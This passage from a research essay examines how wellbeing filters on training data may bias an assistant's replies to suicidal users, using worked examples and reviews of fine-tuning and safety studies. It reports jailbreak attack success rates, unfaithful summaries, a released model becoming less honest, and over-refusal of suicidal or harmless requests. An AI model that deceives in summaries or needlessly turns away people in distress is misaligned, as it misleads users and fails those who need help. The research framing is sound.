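P(Y, S=1 | X) = P(Y | X, S=1) × P(S=1 | X)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(S=1|X) gives

P(Y | X, S=1) = P(S=1 | X, Y) × P(Y | X) / P(S=1 | X).

The apparent risk equals the true risk multiplied by the share of conversations the filter keeps among users in crisis who sent a given message, divided by the share it keeps among everyone who sent that message. If the two shares are the same, the apparent risk equals the true risk.

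The formula is easier to use with odds. *How to be fair?* (2024), which deals with discrimination in data sets, derives a version in which selection multiplies the odds of an outcome by the ratio of two keep rates. Here the ratio is the keep rate for people in crisis divided by the keep rate for everyone else. If a filter keeps half of the conversations from people in crisis and all of the others, it halves the odds of crisis in the filtered data.

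The simplest case is a filter that uses X alone. Suppose a keyword rule removes every conversation that opens with "I want to kill myself", whatever comes later. For any other opening message, the rule keeps conversations with people in crisis at the same rate as conversations with everyone else, so the ratio is 1 and the apparent risk is correct. *Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (2019) calls this *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same.

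But the filtered data contain no conversations with the removed opening, so P(S=1|X) is zero there and the formula is undefined. The range of situations that occur in a data set is its *support*, and filtering can only shrink it. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) assumes this in its set-up, where the support of a biased sample always lies within that of the true distribution. An assistant whose conversation data no longer include explicit messages has to rely on pretraining, on the developer's safety data, or on what it can generalise from milder messages.

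The remaining conversations are also unrepresentative in difficulty. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates medical data in which hard-to-predict cases are more likely to be included, and data in which easy ones are. A keyword rule that filters out explicit statements creates something like the first situation among users in crisis, because it removes the people whose state is obvious and leaves the doubtful cases.

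A developer can thin such conversations instead of removing them all. Keeping a random 10% of the explicit messages, for example, leaves the model with examples to learn from and preserves the relation between messages and replies. The model will fit these messages less well, because a neural network uses the same parameters for every message and fits common ones best, but this is a much smaller problem than having no examples.

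### When the filter reads ahead

Many filters keep or remove whole conversations. If a user opens with something vague and mentions suicide six messages later, the filter removes everything, including the first exchange. It does so based on information that the assistant didn't have when it wrote its first reply.

The same filter can be harmless for the last reply in a conversation and harmful for the first. Given the full transcript, the data are missing at random, because the filter uses only the text. The assistant has nearly all of that text when it writes the last reply, but only one sentence when it writes the first. Suicidal users are more likely to mention suicide later in the conversation, so among people who sent the same opening message, the filter mostly removes those who were in crisis.

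*Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) distinguishes selection that depends only on the input, only on the outcome, or on both. If people in crisis opted out of training twice as often as others, regardless of what they had written, selection would depend only on the outcome, and the odds of crisis would shift by the same factor for every message. A filter that uses later turns of the conversation is harder to deal with, because the shift depends on the message, the assistant's reply, and how much the user then revealed.

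A developer could avoid this by training on single messages together with the conversation before them, as Nie and colleagues do, instead of on whole conversations. The wellbeing filter could then run on only that text, so that it uses X alone. The vague openings of conversations that later turned into crises would stay in the data. Some developers won't want that, since part of the filter's purpose may be to keep everything a suicidal person wrote out of the training set.

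### An example with 1,000 messages

The following numbers are invented, but they show how a filter that reads ahead can damage the data without making a single mistake.

A thousand people send an assistant the same ambiguous message, and 500 of them are in crisis. The assistant asks about safety in a random half of the conversations and gives ordinary advice in the rest. Of the people in crisis, 80% disclose it when asked and 20% when not. Nobody else discloses anything. The filter removes every conversation with a disclosure and no others.

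| User and reply | Start | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis, asked | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| In crisis, not asked | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| Not in crisis, asked | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Not in crisis, not asked | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |

Of the 750 conversations left after filtering, 250 are with people in crisis, so their share has fallen from 50% to 33%. The formula gives the same answer. The filter keeps half of the conversations with people in crisis and three quarters of all conversations, so the new share is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 1/3.

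The filter also changed the mix of replies. The assistant asked about safety in 500 of the 1,000 original conversations and in 300 of the 750 that remain, so the share fell from 50% to 40%. Of the 250 conversations the filter removed, 200 contained this question, and those were the ones in which it worked.

The filter removed every conversation in which the assistant asked and the user disclosed. Before filtering, asking led to a disclosure 40% of the time. In the training data, the assistant asks 300 times and no user discloses anything. Anyone who learned only from these conversations would conclude that asking is pointless.

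The filter also creates a false link between the safety question and the user's risk. Before filtering, half of the users were in crisis whether or not the assistant asked the question, because it chose at random whom to ask. In the conversations left after filtering, 17% of the users it asked were in crisis, compared with 44% of those it didn't ask. A risk model that reads the assistant's reply along with the user's message could learn to treat a safety question as a sign of lower risk.

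Randomisation usually protects against this sort of false link, but *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) explains that even a randomised trial can mislead if it takes place within a selected group. In the paper's example, researchers testing a pneumonia drug enrol 70% of severely ill patients but only 30% of mildly ill ones. This selection happens before treatment and depends on severity, so the researchers can correct the result if they know how common severe cases are in the population. The wellbeing filter selects after the "treatment", based on how the person responded to it, so knowing how many people in the population are in crisis wouldn't be enough to correct the result.

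The example assumes that half of the people who send an ambiguous message are in crisis, which is probably too high. The next table varies the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Crisis rate | Share of replies that ask |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% → 33% | 50% → 40% |
| Filter catches only 80% of disclosures | 50% → 37.5% | 50% → 42.5% |
| 10% of senders in crisis | 10% → 5.3% | 50% → 48.4% |
| 1% of senders in crisis | 1% → 0.5% | 50% → 49.8% |
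| 10% in crisis, and the question itself triggers false alarms | 10% → 5.8% | 50% → 43.0% |

When crises are rare, filtering still cuts the apparent risk by about half, but it hardly changes the mix of replies. For realistic messages, the claim that filtering distorts the risk is therefore more robust than the claim that imitation will teach the assistant to stop asking, which is weaker than the first version of the example suggests.

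The last row is an exception. It assumes that the filter also scans the assistant's words, and that the word "suicide" in the assistant's question makes it wrongly remove 20% of the conversations in which the assistant asked someone who wasn't in crisis. This removes 90 replies that ask the question, more than twice the 40 lost to true disclosures. This problem is worth checking for early because it is easy to test and fairly easy to fix. The test is to compare the filter's flag rates on harmless conversations with and without a safety question.

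### What each training method learns

A model trained by imitation learns the mix of replies left after filtering. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, shows that fine-tuning only on examples with positive reward pulls the model towards the distribution of those examples. If 40% of the replies to a message in the training data ask about safety, a model that fits the data perfectly will ask about it 40% of the time.

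*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) describes the same thing in terms of reward. Fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective with a sparse reward, so keeping a reply works like giving it a reward of 1, and removing it works like giving it a reward of 0. In the example, the filter keeps 60% of replies that ask about safety and 90% of replies that don't. It therefore rewards the assistant for keeping people from talking about suicide, although the developer never meant it to.

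This applies to developers who train on the replies their assistant gave. Nie and colleagues use newly generated replies instead, so Meta's imitation set wouldn't inherit the 40% directly. The result would depend on what the reward models that pick those replies had learned.

The annotators for Meta's main reward model don't see what the user disclosed later, so the filter can't bias their judgement of a particular message, though it does affect which messages they see. The filter is more likely to bias the models that predict user behaviour, because they are trained on what users did next.

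Suppose the developer rewards replies after which the user keeps talking. Every user who discloses a crisis when asked has kept talking. If half of the other users in the example also keep talking, then before filtering, 70% of users keep talking after the question and 55% after ordinary advice. After filtering, the rate is 50% for both, so the question loses its entire advantage on this measure.

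A risk model trained to estimate the chance of crisis from the opening message will learn the changed crisis rate, which is 33% if all 750 remaining users are labeled correctly. In practice the labels would probably be less accurate. The 250 remaining users in crisis never disclosed it, so reviewers would tend to mark them as fine, and the learned rate could fall close to zero.

These errors carry over into reinforcement learning through the reward. In Meta's version, the model writes a single reply to a fixed conversation history, and training improves only that reply. If the reply is a safety question, no simulated user can answer "yes, I've been thinking about it", so the question gets credit only if the reward model already scores it highly.

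Reward models are also unreliable where they have little training data. Nie and colleagues found this with version 12 of their model. Their reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of user traffic but only 43.7% of internal traffic, and in live tests the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. They concluded that version 12 had overfitted to the user traffic used to build the reward model, and they now try to keep such win rates below 65%. That failure concerned engagement rather than distress, but a reward model will also score replies to a suicidal message whether or not its training data included any such messages. If a filter removes all examples of some kinds of conversation, more of the reward model's scores will be guesses.

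### When the bias is zero or small

The filter does not bias the apparent risk if, among people who sent the same message, it keeps the same share of those in crisis as of everyone else. Random loss meets this condition, and so does a filter that uses only what the assistant could see, as long as some examples of that message remain. He et al. prove a similar condition for experiments, where the result still holds after selection if selection is independent of the outcome the person would have had under the treatment.

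The bias is also small when a message makes clear whether the sender is in crisis. Suppose a filter halves the odds of crisis in the data. If 50% of the people who send a message are in crisis, the apparent risk drops to 33%. If 99% are, it drops only to 98%, which wouldn't change how a sensible assistant replies. The main worry is therefore vague messages, and an assistant could do well on a test of explicit ones even if it handles vague ones badly.

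McMilin's experiments support this. In an artificial data set, McMilin kept only about 5% of the records, chosen so that two unrelated variables became correlated. When the input contained the causes of the outcome, this selection left the relation between them largely unchanged, but without those causes it produced a strong correlation where none had existed.

Language models showed a similar pattern. McMilin gave models from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo sentences such as "In 1953, [blank] was a teenager" and asked for the missing pronoun. The date doesn't indicate the person's gender, yet the models were more likely to choose a female pronoun when the date was later. McMilin's explanation is that access to resources depended more on gender in earlier periods, so sources such as Wikipedia include fewer women from then. If so, the models learned who gets written about. Model size made relatively little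 difference, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback seemed to matter most.

McMilin couldn't inspect the models' training data, so selection is still only a proposed cause. A vague message about being tired also contains more information than a date, since tone and context provide some evidence. But the result is a reason to doubt that a larger model alone will solve the problem. If the input doesn't contain the answer, the model has to rely on rates from its training data.

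The training method can also limit the damage. If clinicians write the replies and judge the risk of a vague message from wider experience, the crisis rate in the conversations left after filtering doesn't affect their judgment. A light update also changes the model less. Meta's reinforcement learning penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, which should preserve some of what it had already learned about distress. However, the reference is a moving average that includes intermediate checkpoints, so it can drift along with the model.

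### When the assistant could overreact

Under the same formula, the apparent risk rises instead if the filter keeps a larger share of people in crisis than of everyone else. This can happen with messages about grief, for example, if the filter removes mourners because they write openly about death but keeps people in crisis because they only hint at it.

Suppose 1,000 people write that they have been crying since a funeral, and 50 of them are in crisis. The filter keeps 90% of those 50, because they are guarded in what they write, but only 60% of the other 950. The filtered data then includes 45 people in crisis and 570 who aren't, so the crisis rate rises from 5% to 7.3%. The increase is modest, but it shows that a distress filter won't necessarily make an assistant complacent.

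Filtering out harmful exchanges can make the remaining replies more cautious while lowering the apparent risk. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people who send a vague message are in crisis, and the assistant gives a hotline number to a random half of the 1,000. If the filter removes every conversation in which someone in crisis got no number, it removes 50. The crisis rate drops from 10% to 5.3%, while the share of replies with a hotline number rises from 50% to 52.6%. A risk model trained on these data would estimate a lower risk, and a model trained to imitate the replies would give the number slightly more often.

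The errors can be much larger when the filter removes every conversation of a certain kind, because the model then learns how those messages relate to risk only from the developer's own safety examples. Suppose the filter removes every conversation about crying after a funeral, and the developer adds 200 written examples, 180 of which involve suicidal thoughts. The crisis rate for that message is then 90% in the training data, while the true rate is 5%. Safety data therefore needs to include people who are sad but safe, in roughly the proportion in which they actually write.

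A developer can often find the direction of the bias by comparing removed and kept conversations that begin in the same way. The filter lowers the apparent risk if people in crisis make up a larger share of the removed conversations than of the kept ones, and raises it if they make up a smaller share. In the 1,000-message example, everyone the filter removed was in crisis, so it lowered the apparent risk. The direction is harder to find in the funeral example. Only 5 of the 385 removed conversations came from people in crisis, but the filter kept another 45 from people in crisis who had revealed so little that a reviewer might well miss them too.

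## Predict the effect from experiments on filtered training data

Theory can predict which way a filter biases an assistant, but not by how much. Comparing two assistants that differ only in the filter would show the size of the effect. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison as of December 2026, though a large developer may well have run one privately.

Researchers have removed many other things from training data and tested the resulting models. The table ranks these experiments by how closely they resemble a wellbeing filter. The ranking depends most on the stage of training, because continual training adjusts a finished assistant, while a pretraining filter shapes a model from scratch.

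| Rank | What the researchers left out | Stage | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety examples, or real user chats | Post-training | Safety scores, general skills, faithful summaries |
| 2 | Examples that a judge model considered unsafe | Post-training | Resistance to attacks |
| 3 | One kind of harm, with another kept | Post-training | Refusals of the missing kind |
| 4 | Toxic or unsafe text | Pretraining | Toxic output, recognition of toxicity, resistance to attacks |
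| 5 | Medical or biological text | Pretraining | Knowledge, recognition of the topic |

None of these experiments was designed to measure how a model treats people in distress. Most concern toxic text in pretraining, so they are fairly indirect evidence.

### What toxicity filters cost

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) showed that detoxified models were worse at handling text by and about minority groups, including text in minority dialects. A wellbeing filter that misclassifies grief as crisis could similarly make an assistant worse at responding to bereaved people.

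*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining data made models produce less of it, but also made them worse at identifying it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained copies of the open model OLMo, each with one billion parameters. Every copy got the same amount of clean web text, plus posts from the abusive forum 4chan that made up 0% to 25% of its data. Copies trained on more 4chan posts were better at recognising toxic statements.

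The concept of toxicity also became easier to find inside the model. Li and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a text is toxic. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the 25% model than in the clean one, and more of them reached high accuracy.

Their explanation is that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so it stores some features in overlapping directions. If v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, its *entanglement* is its largest overlap with any other feature:

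E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|.

In a tiny artificial model, a rare feature was more entangled than the others, and it became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. If distress works the same way, an assistant that rarely sees it might store it close to something more common, such as ordinary tiredness. This is speculative, since pretraining text contains plenty of distress.

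Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on a standard test. "Steering" means pushing the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it generates text.

| Method | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
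| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was initially more toxic than the clean model, but less toxic after each detoxification method. When 4chan posts made up more than about 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. Strong steering also harmed general language ability more in the 4chan model than in the clean one.

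The size of the benefit depends heavily on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, which is what user conversations are most often used for, the difference was under two points. These results are decent evidence that a model learns a concept better when its training data includes it, but weak evidence that this matters much after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Removing unsafe text without replacing it

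In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared removing unsafe text with rewriting it. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text that a classifier had scored for safety, gave them the usual safety training, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Then they measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

With unfiltered pretraining data, 38.8% of the requests succeeded. The rate rose to 43.8% when the researchers kept only the safest text. It fell to 33.6% when they added unsafe text rewritten to explain its dangers, to 25.1% when they also added refusals of harmful requests, and to 20.0% with essays on why the content was harmful.

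Maini and colleagues attribute the rise to 43.8% to a lack of unsafe patterns in the model's training data. The safest subset was also less varied, which could account for part of the rise. The five points lost by filtering are small next to the 24 points gained by adding suitable material. This suggests that developers with a wellbeing filter can affect the outcome more through the examples they add than through what they remove.

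Rewriting doesn't always help, though. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer succeeded 43.0% of the time against a model pretrained on rewritten unsafe text, compared with 30.6% against a model pretrained without the explicitly unsafe text. Removing everything related to the unsafe material brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The explicit material was evidently not the only source of the unsafe behaviour, and a filter broad enough to remove the other sources also removed a lot of useful knowledge.

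### Facts are easier to filter out than behaviour

Filtering works much better when the target is factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained without text related to biological threats, resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of training on the missing knowledge. The paper suggests that toxicity filters work less well because a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge, whereas precise facts come from a small set of documents.

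Responding to distress involves both facts and tendencies. The number of a crisis line in a small country is a fact that might appear in few documents. Noticing that a user sounds hopeless, and asking about it, is more of a tendency. If the hypothesis is right, filtering user conversations won't by itself erase that tendency, which supports the view that removing them matters little.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested what models can still do with a topic after it is filtered out of their pretraining data. They filtered medical text from the data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases. For the largest models, an unfiltered model could match the medical performance of a model trained with the word-level filter using about 1/7,000 of the computing power.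 Matching a model trained with the document filter took about 1/30.

The filtered models could still recognize medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. This is worrying by analogy, because an assistant has to notice that a conversation is sad and also distinguish between grief, a passive wish to be dead, and a suicide plan.

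Rathi and Radford also trained the chat versions of their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained on data with medical words removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered the others. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A wellbeing filter also removes whole conversations. If it had a similar effect, a model later trained to give crisis responses could give them to people who don't need them.

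Rathi and Radford's own explanation points to a serious weakness in the analogy. They think the filtered models recognised medicine because its vocabulary was unfamiliar to them. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in an unfamiliar way, so a model can't recognise it by its vocabulary. The same is true of veiled distress. "I can't do this anymore" contains no unusual words, so an assistant that had seen few such messages from people in crisis couldn't recognise it that way either.

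### Removing safety examples after pretraining

The most relevant experiments use Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for post-training. Its safety data trains models to refuse unsafe requests and to answer harmless requests that look unsafe. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports the results of fine-tuning the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each time leaving out a different part of the data.

Without the safety data, the safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the average of the eleven other scores fell only from 57.1 to 56.5. Without WildChat, the collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the safety score rose slightly to 95.2, while a score for general chat quality fell from 12.4 to 7.5. The rise in the safety score may be chance, because that score could vary by a point or two between training runs.

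When the developers removed a whole collection of user conversations, including distressed ones, safety didn't get worse. It did get considerably worse when they removed the dedicated safety data. This is about the best evidence available that a wellbeing filter does little harm, so a developer who filters user traffic but keeps good safety data might lose nothing.

But the safety data mainly covered requests that a model should refuse or handle carefully, and the safety score seems to measure how a model handles those requests. An assistant that answers a veiled suicidal message with sleep tips has not complied with a harmful request, so the score could easily miss this failure.

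Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, removed the safety data from two stages of the same recipe: supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. They were studying a side effect of safety training, in which a model summarising a document may quietly soften or reverse a claim that conflicts with what it has learned. They measured this as the share of faithful summaries when a document's claim agreed with the model minus the share when the claim disagreed, using documents that were otherwise identical.

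| Measure | With safety data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, after fine-tuning | 88.2 | 49.6 |
| Safety, after preference training | 80.1 | 48.4 |
| General skills, after fine-tuning | 67.4 | 59.5 |
| General skills, after preference training | 64.3 | 59.1 |
| Faithfulness gap, after fine-tuning | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Faithfulness gap, after preference training | 21.8 | 20.2 |

The safety score nearly halved. Llama's pretraining text must contain a great deal about danger and harm, but that alone didn't make its replies safe. This counts against the simplest version of the opposing argument, that pretraining alone teaches an assistant what it needs to help people in crisis. General skills also fell by five to eight points, much more than in the Tülu 3 developers' own test, so safety data may not always be as separate from everything else as they concluded.

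Most of the faithfulness gap, however, remained after the researchers removed the safety data, so other training data must also teach models to rewrite claims they disagree with. Removing a category of examples doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour people associate with it. An assistant trained without conversations from distressed users could still be attentive to distress, but it could also still be too cautious.

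The small change in the overall gap also hides a larger change on safety topics. Removing the safety data made summaries on those topics 7.5 percentage points more faithful after preference training, but summaries on factual and mathematical topics became slightly less faithful, which partly offset the gain. A wellbeing filter could likewise have opposite effects on, say, grieving users and suicidal ones, and an average over both would show almost no effect.

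### Why reading the data isn't enough

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that developers can predict a filter's effect by reading what it removes. It compares several ways of filtering the Tülu data, using models with one to eight billion parameters. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded against the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training data | First attack (GCG) | Second attack (ActorBreaker) |
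|---|---|---|
| All of it | 47.7% | 43.0% |
| Random examples removed | 52.0% | 41.7% |
| Examples removed by a judge model | 47.3% | 39.7% |
| The paper's own selection | 37.0% | 36.3% |

Removing the examples that a judge model picked made little difference. The paper's method, which traces a loss of safety back to particular training examples, did much better. So examples that look unsafe often don't make a model unsafe. Similarly, the number of distressed conversations a filter removes may be a poor predictor of how much the assistant changes.

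In the row for random removal, success of the first attack rose by about four points. Anyone who tests a wellbeing filter should therefore also train a model with the same number of conversations removed at random, or they may mistake an effect of having less data for an effect of the filter.

The conversations that remain after filtering can also have harmful effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for small sets of ordinary-looking training examples, typically about 150 per set, that change a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. They found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including recommending self-harm. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many of the sets also worked on larger models and other model families.

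Machine-learning researchers predicted which behaviour a training set would cause, and were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time on the same 64 sets.

Ye and colleagues were looking for side effects, so their count doesn't show how common side effects are in normal training data. A data set could also qualify with a fairly small effect, as long as the behaviour became more frequent and appeared in at least three responses. But side effects do happen by accident. Ye and colleagues mention that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a data set of business skills and found after release that it had made the model less honest. A developer therefore can't assume that training on data without any distress in it will leave the model's treatment of distress unchanged. Asking a strong model to predict side effects before training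 takes little compute, and it seems to work better than asking colleagues.

### Whether safety transfers between kinds of harm

A filter would do little damage if assistants could learn how to treat people in crisis from examples of other dangers. Several experiments have tested this kind of transfer, but none has tested it between distress and another subject.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) is about models that take images and text and can mark where something is in a picture. A biased request might ask the model to point out which person in a photo is the thief. A Qwen model trained only on directly harmful requests refused 73.4% of these biased requests. When trained only on biased requests, it refused 78.5% of directly harmful requests, but only 25.6% on another test set that was new to it. Training on both kinds covered more than training on either alone.

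The form of the examples also mattered. Safety training that used only questions about images hardly changed how the model handled harmful requests to mark things in images. If safety training on text also carries over poorly from one form to another, a few hundred single messages with model replies might not teach an assistant to handle a conversation in which the danger appears gradually.

Transfer may have a physical basis in shared parameters. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters that models use to write harmful answers. In models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, setting at most about one in 100,000 to zero sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers used tricks that normally get past a model's refusals. Parameters they found using only requests for malware also mattered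 for hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

This makes it plausible that a model can learn not to give out suicide methods without seeing many examples about suicide, but it is less encouraging about the rest of the task. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, so recognising harm and producing it are at least partly separate. They also refused more harmless requests for financial advice. Orgad and colleagues didn't test whether a model can learn to comfort someone from examples about malware, and it's hard to see why a model would.

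Filters can also work on kinds of harm missing from their own training. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a filter that uses a reference model trained on harmful examples. The researchers left privacy violations out of that model's training, then included them in the data to be filtered. The resulting assistant was still much safer than one with ordinary fine-tuning. A wellbeing filter might likewise catch kinds of distress that its designers never listed, which would make the gap in the training data wider than documented.

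Safety learned early can also survive later training that contains no safety data. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), models given safety data between pretraining and fine-tuning still resisted most attacks after fine-tuning on general data with no safety prompts. This is good news for a developer whose user traffic contains no distress, although it doesn't show what happens after many rounds of training.

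The most relevant evidence comes from *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which tested four models on 2,160 simulated crisis scenarios and had each response rated by whether it improved or worsened the situation. Three models did much worse at the most extreme stage. The paper suggests that safety training on moderate cases had failed to carry over to extreme ones. But every case at that stage was about homicide, one of the hardest topics anyway, so the severity of the crisis may not be the reason. The models also did fairly badly at the first stage, where signs of distress were still subtle and between 26.0% and 76.4% of responses improved the situation, depending on the model. This fits the worry about veiled messages, but the researchers didn't control what the models had trained on, so training data is only one possible cause.

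### When the wrong behaviour transfers

Safety training about other harms can also teach an assistant to turn away people in distress. *Risk and Refusal* tested this by looking inside six open models. The researchers took each model's average internal activity for harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

d = mean activity (harmful) − mean activity (harmless).

Both averages excluded all instructions about suicide and self-harm. The resulting direction d, which represents refusal in general, still helped predict which suicidal posts a model would refuse to engage with.

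To test whether the direction also causes those refusals, they removed it from two of the models. If h is the model's activity at some point and u is d scaled to length 1, the altered activity is

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

The models refused fewer suicidal posts after the direction was removed. So they had turned suicidal people away partly because they had learned to reject other kinds of request. Most of the eight models in the wider test almost never refused, but Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the data set.

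Refusing less didn't make the replies reliably safer. The researchers scored replies with a checklist of 29 faults, such as overlooking what the person had said or agreeing with harmful beliefs. Removing the refusal direction raised the risk of these faults in several cases. Telling the model that a post expressed suicidal thoughts also made it engage more without reliably improving its replies. A prompt containing a protocol that clinicians helped write consistently reduced both refusals and faults.

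Recognising distress was again not enough, so an assistant also needs examples of good replies, some of which a wellbeing filter removes. But the protocol worked without any change to the training data, so a developer may be able to make up for a gap in training by writing better instructions, at least for posts as explicit as many of those on a suicide forum.

### From toxicity to distress

A toxicity filter has an obvious benefit to weigh against its drawbacks, because the model learns to write fewer insults. A wellbeing filter mostly removes messages that the assistant would never have written itself, and the assistant still has to recognise distress and respond to it. Apart from privacy, the filter's main benefit is removing the assistant's bad replies, and it does that poorly if it misses as many of them as the general moderation systems did.

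In most of these experiments, a model scores well by refusing. A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless to someone who has just said that they want to die. A developer therefore can't conclude from a better safety score after filtering that the model will be better for people in crisis.

The loss of recognition is more likely to carry over, because distress, like toxicity, often depends on how someone uses ordinary words. The loss would probably be smaller than in the toxicity experiments, however. Li and colleagues compared models that had seen no 4chan posts with models that had seen many, whereas a wellbeing filter removes only a tiny share of messages, and only late in training. The toxicity experiments also used small models, and in Rathi and Radford's tests, larger models were better at recognizing a removed topic.

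If a developer keeps a good set of crisis examples, any damage from filtering should appear mainly in replies to vague messages and in the assistant's ability to distinguish degrees of distress. The Tülu results suggest a much larger loss if the developer filters the traffic and has few such examples, or only ones that end in a hotline number. No experiment so far supports a numerical estimate for either case.

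## Follow the effect over repeated rounds of training

A developer who updates an assistant every month filters and trains again each time, so a decline in the quality of its replies that is too small to notice in one update could grow over a dozen. The model may gradually get worse at responding to distress because it no longer trains on examples. Later rounds may also filter replies that earlier filtering has already changed. People who get poor replies may stop using the assistant, leaving fewer of their conversations for later training.

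### Forgetting after harmless training

A model can lose safe behaviour when developers fine-tune it on data that contains nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed this with Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful requests, up from 5.5%. The rate for a Llama 2 chat model rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Later experiments found the same problem in newer models.

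The size of the loss varies widely. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 2 model safety training, then fine-tuned it on a single harmless task. The model then complied with 66.0% of harmful requests if the task was school mathematics, 46.4% if it was programming, and 6.2% if it was labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Mathematics did less damage in *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026), where fine-tuning Qwen2 on it changed the rate of harmful answers by less than three percentage points on each of three tests. The Llama 2 model may have been more vulnerable because its safety training used only 10,000 examples.

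Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 23.8% on one test and from 3.5% to 21.5% on another after training on Alpaca, although *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes no obvious drop in its safety. The other two models tested lost more. The effect also grew with the amount of data. Training Qwen2.5 on a random 1,000 examples from Alpaca raised its rate of harmful answers only from 6.5% to 9.0%, while training it on 10,000 raised the rate to 51.5%. A developer could therefore see almost no change after one small update and a large change after several.

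Zhang and colleagues also compared Llama 3's internal activity before and after training on harmless data. The model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more inclined to comply. Similarly, some models label a message as a sign of crisis and then answer it badly. Asking a user about suicide interrupts the usual helpful answer, much as a refusal does, so the habit of asking could fade in the same way. This is an inference, because all these experiments measured answers to harmful requests, not replies to people in distress.

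### Several harmless rounds in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) ran the closest experiment to continual training in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained open models in three harmless rounds, on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. On average, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 33.5%, Mistral's from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Gemma 2's only from 2.1% to 8.5%.

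The rise wasn't always steady. In one order, Mistral's rate dropped from 72.9% to 57.9% in the last round. Llama 3's rate after the round of science questions was 10.4% when that round came first, but averaged 47.7% when it came last. A round that looks safe when tested alone may therefore do more damage after other rounds.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a Llama 2 chat model on medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. They scored its safety out of 100 by averaging its refusal of harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from bias. The score fell with each round, from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9.

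Harmless training also made one model less overcautious. Before the three rounds, Llama 3 refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests that looked dangerous, and afterwards it refused 12.3%. If replies to distress change in the same way, forgetting would make an assistant more likely to miss a veiled suicidal message, but less likely to recite a hotline number to someone who is grieving but not suicidal.

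These models had at most nine billion parameters, and the researchers added no safety data in the rounds described so far. Developers such as Meta do add it, so their assistants should forget less.

### What rehearsal restores

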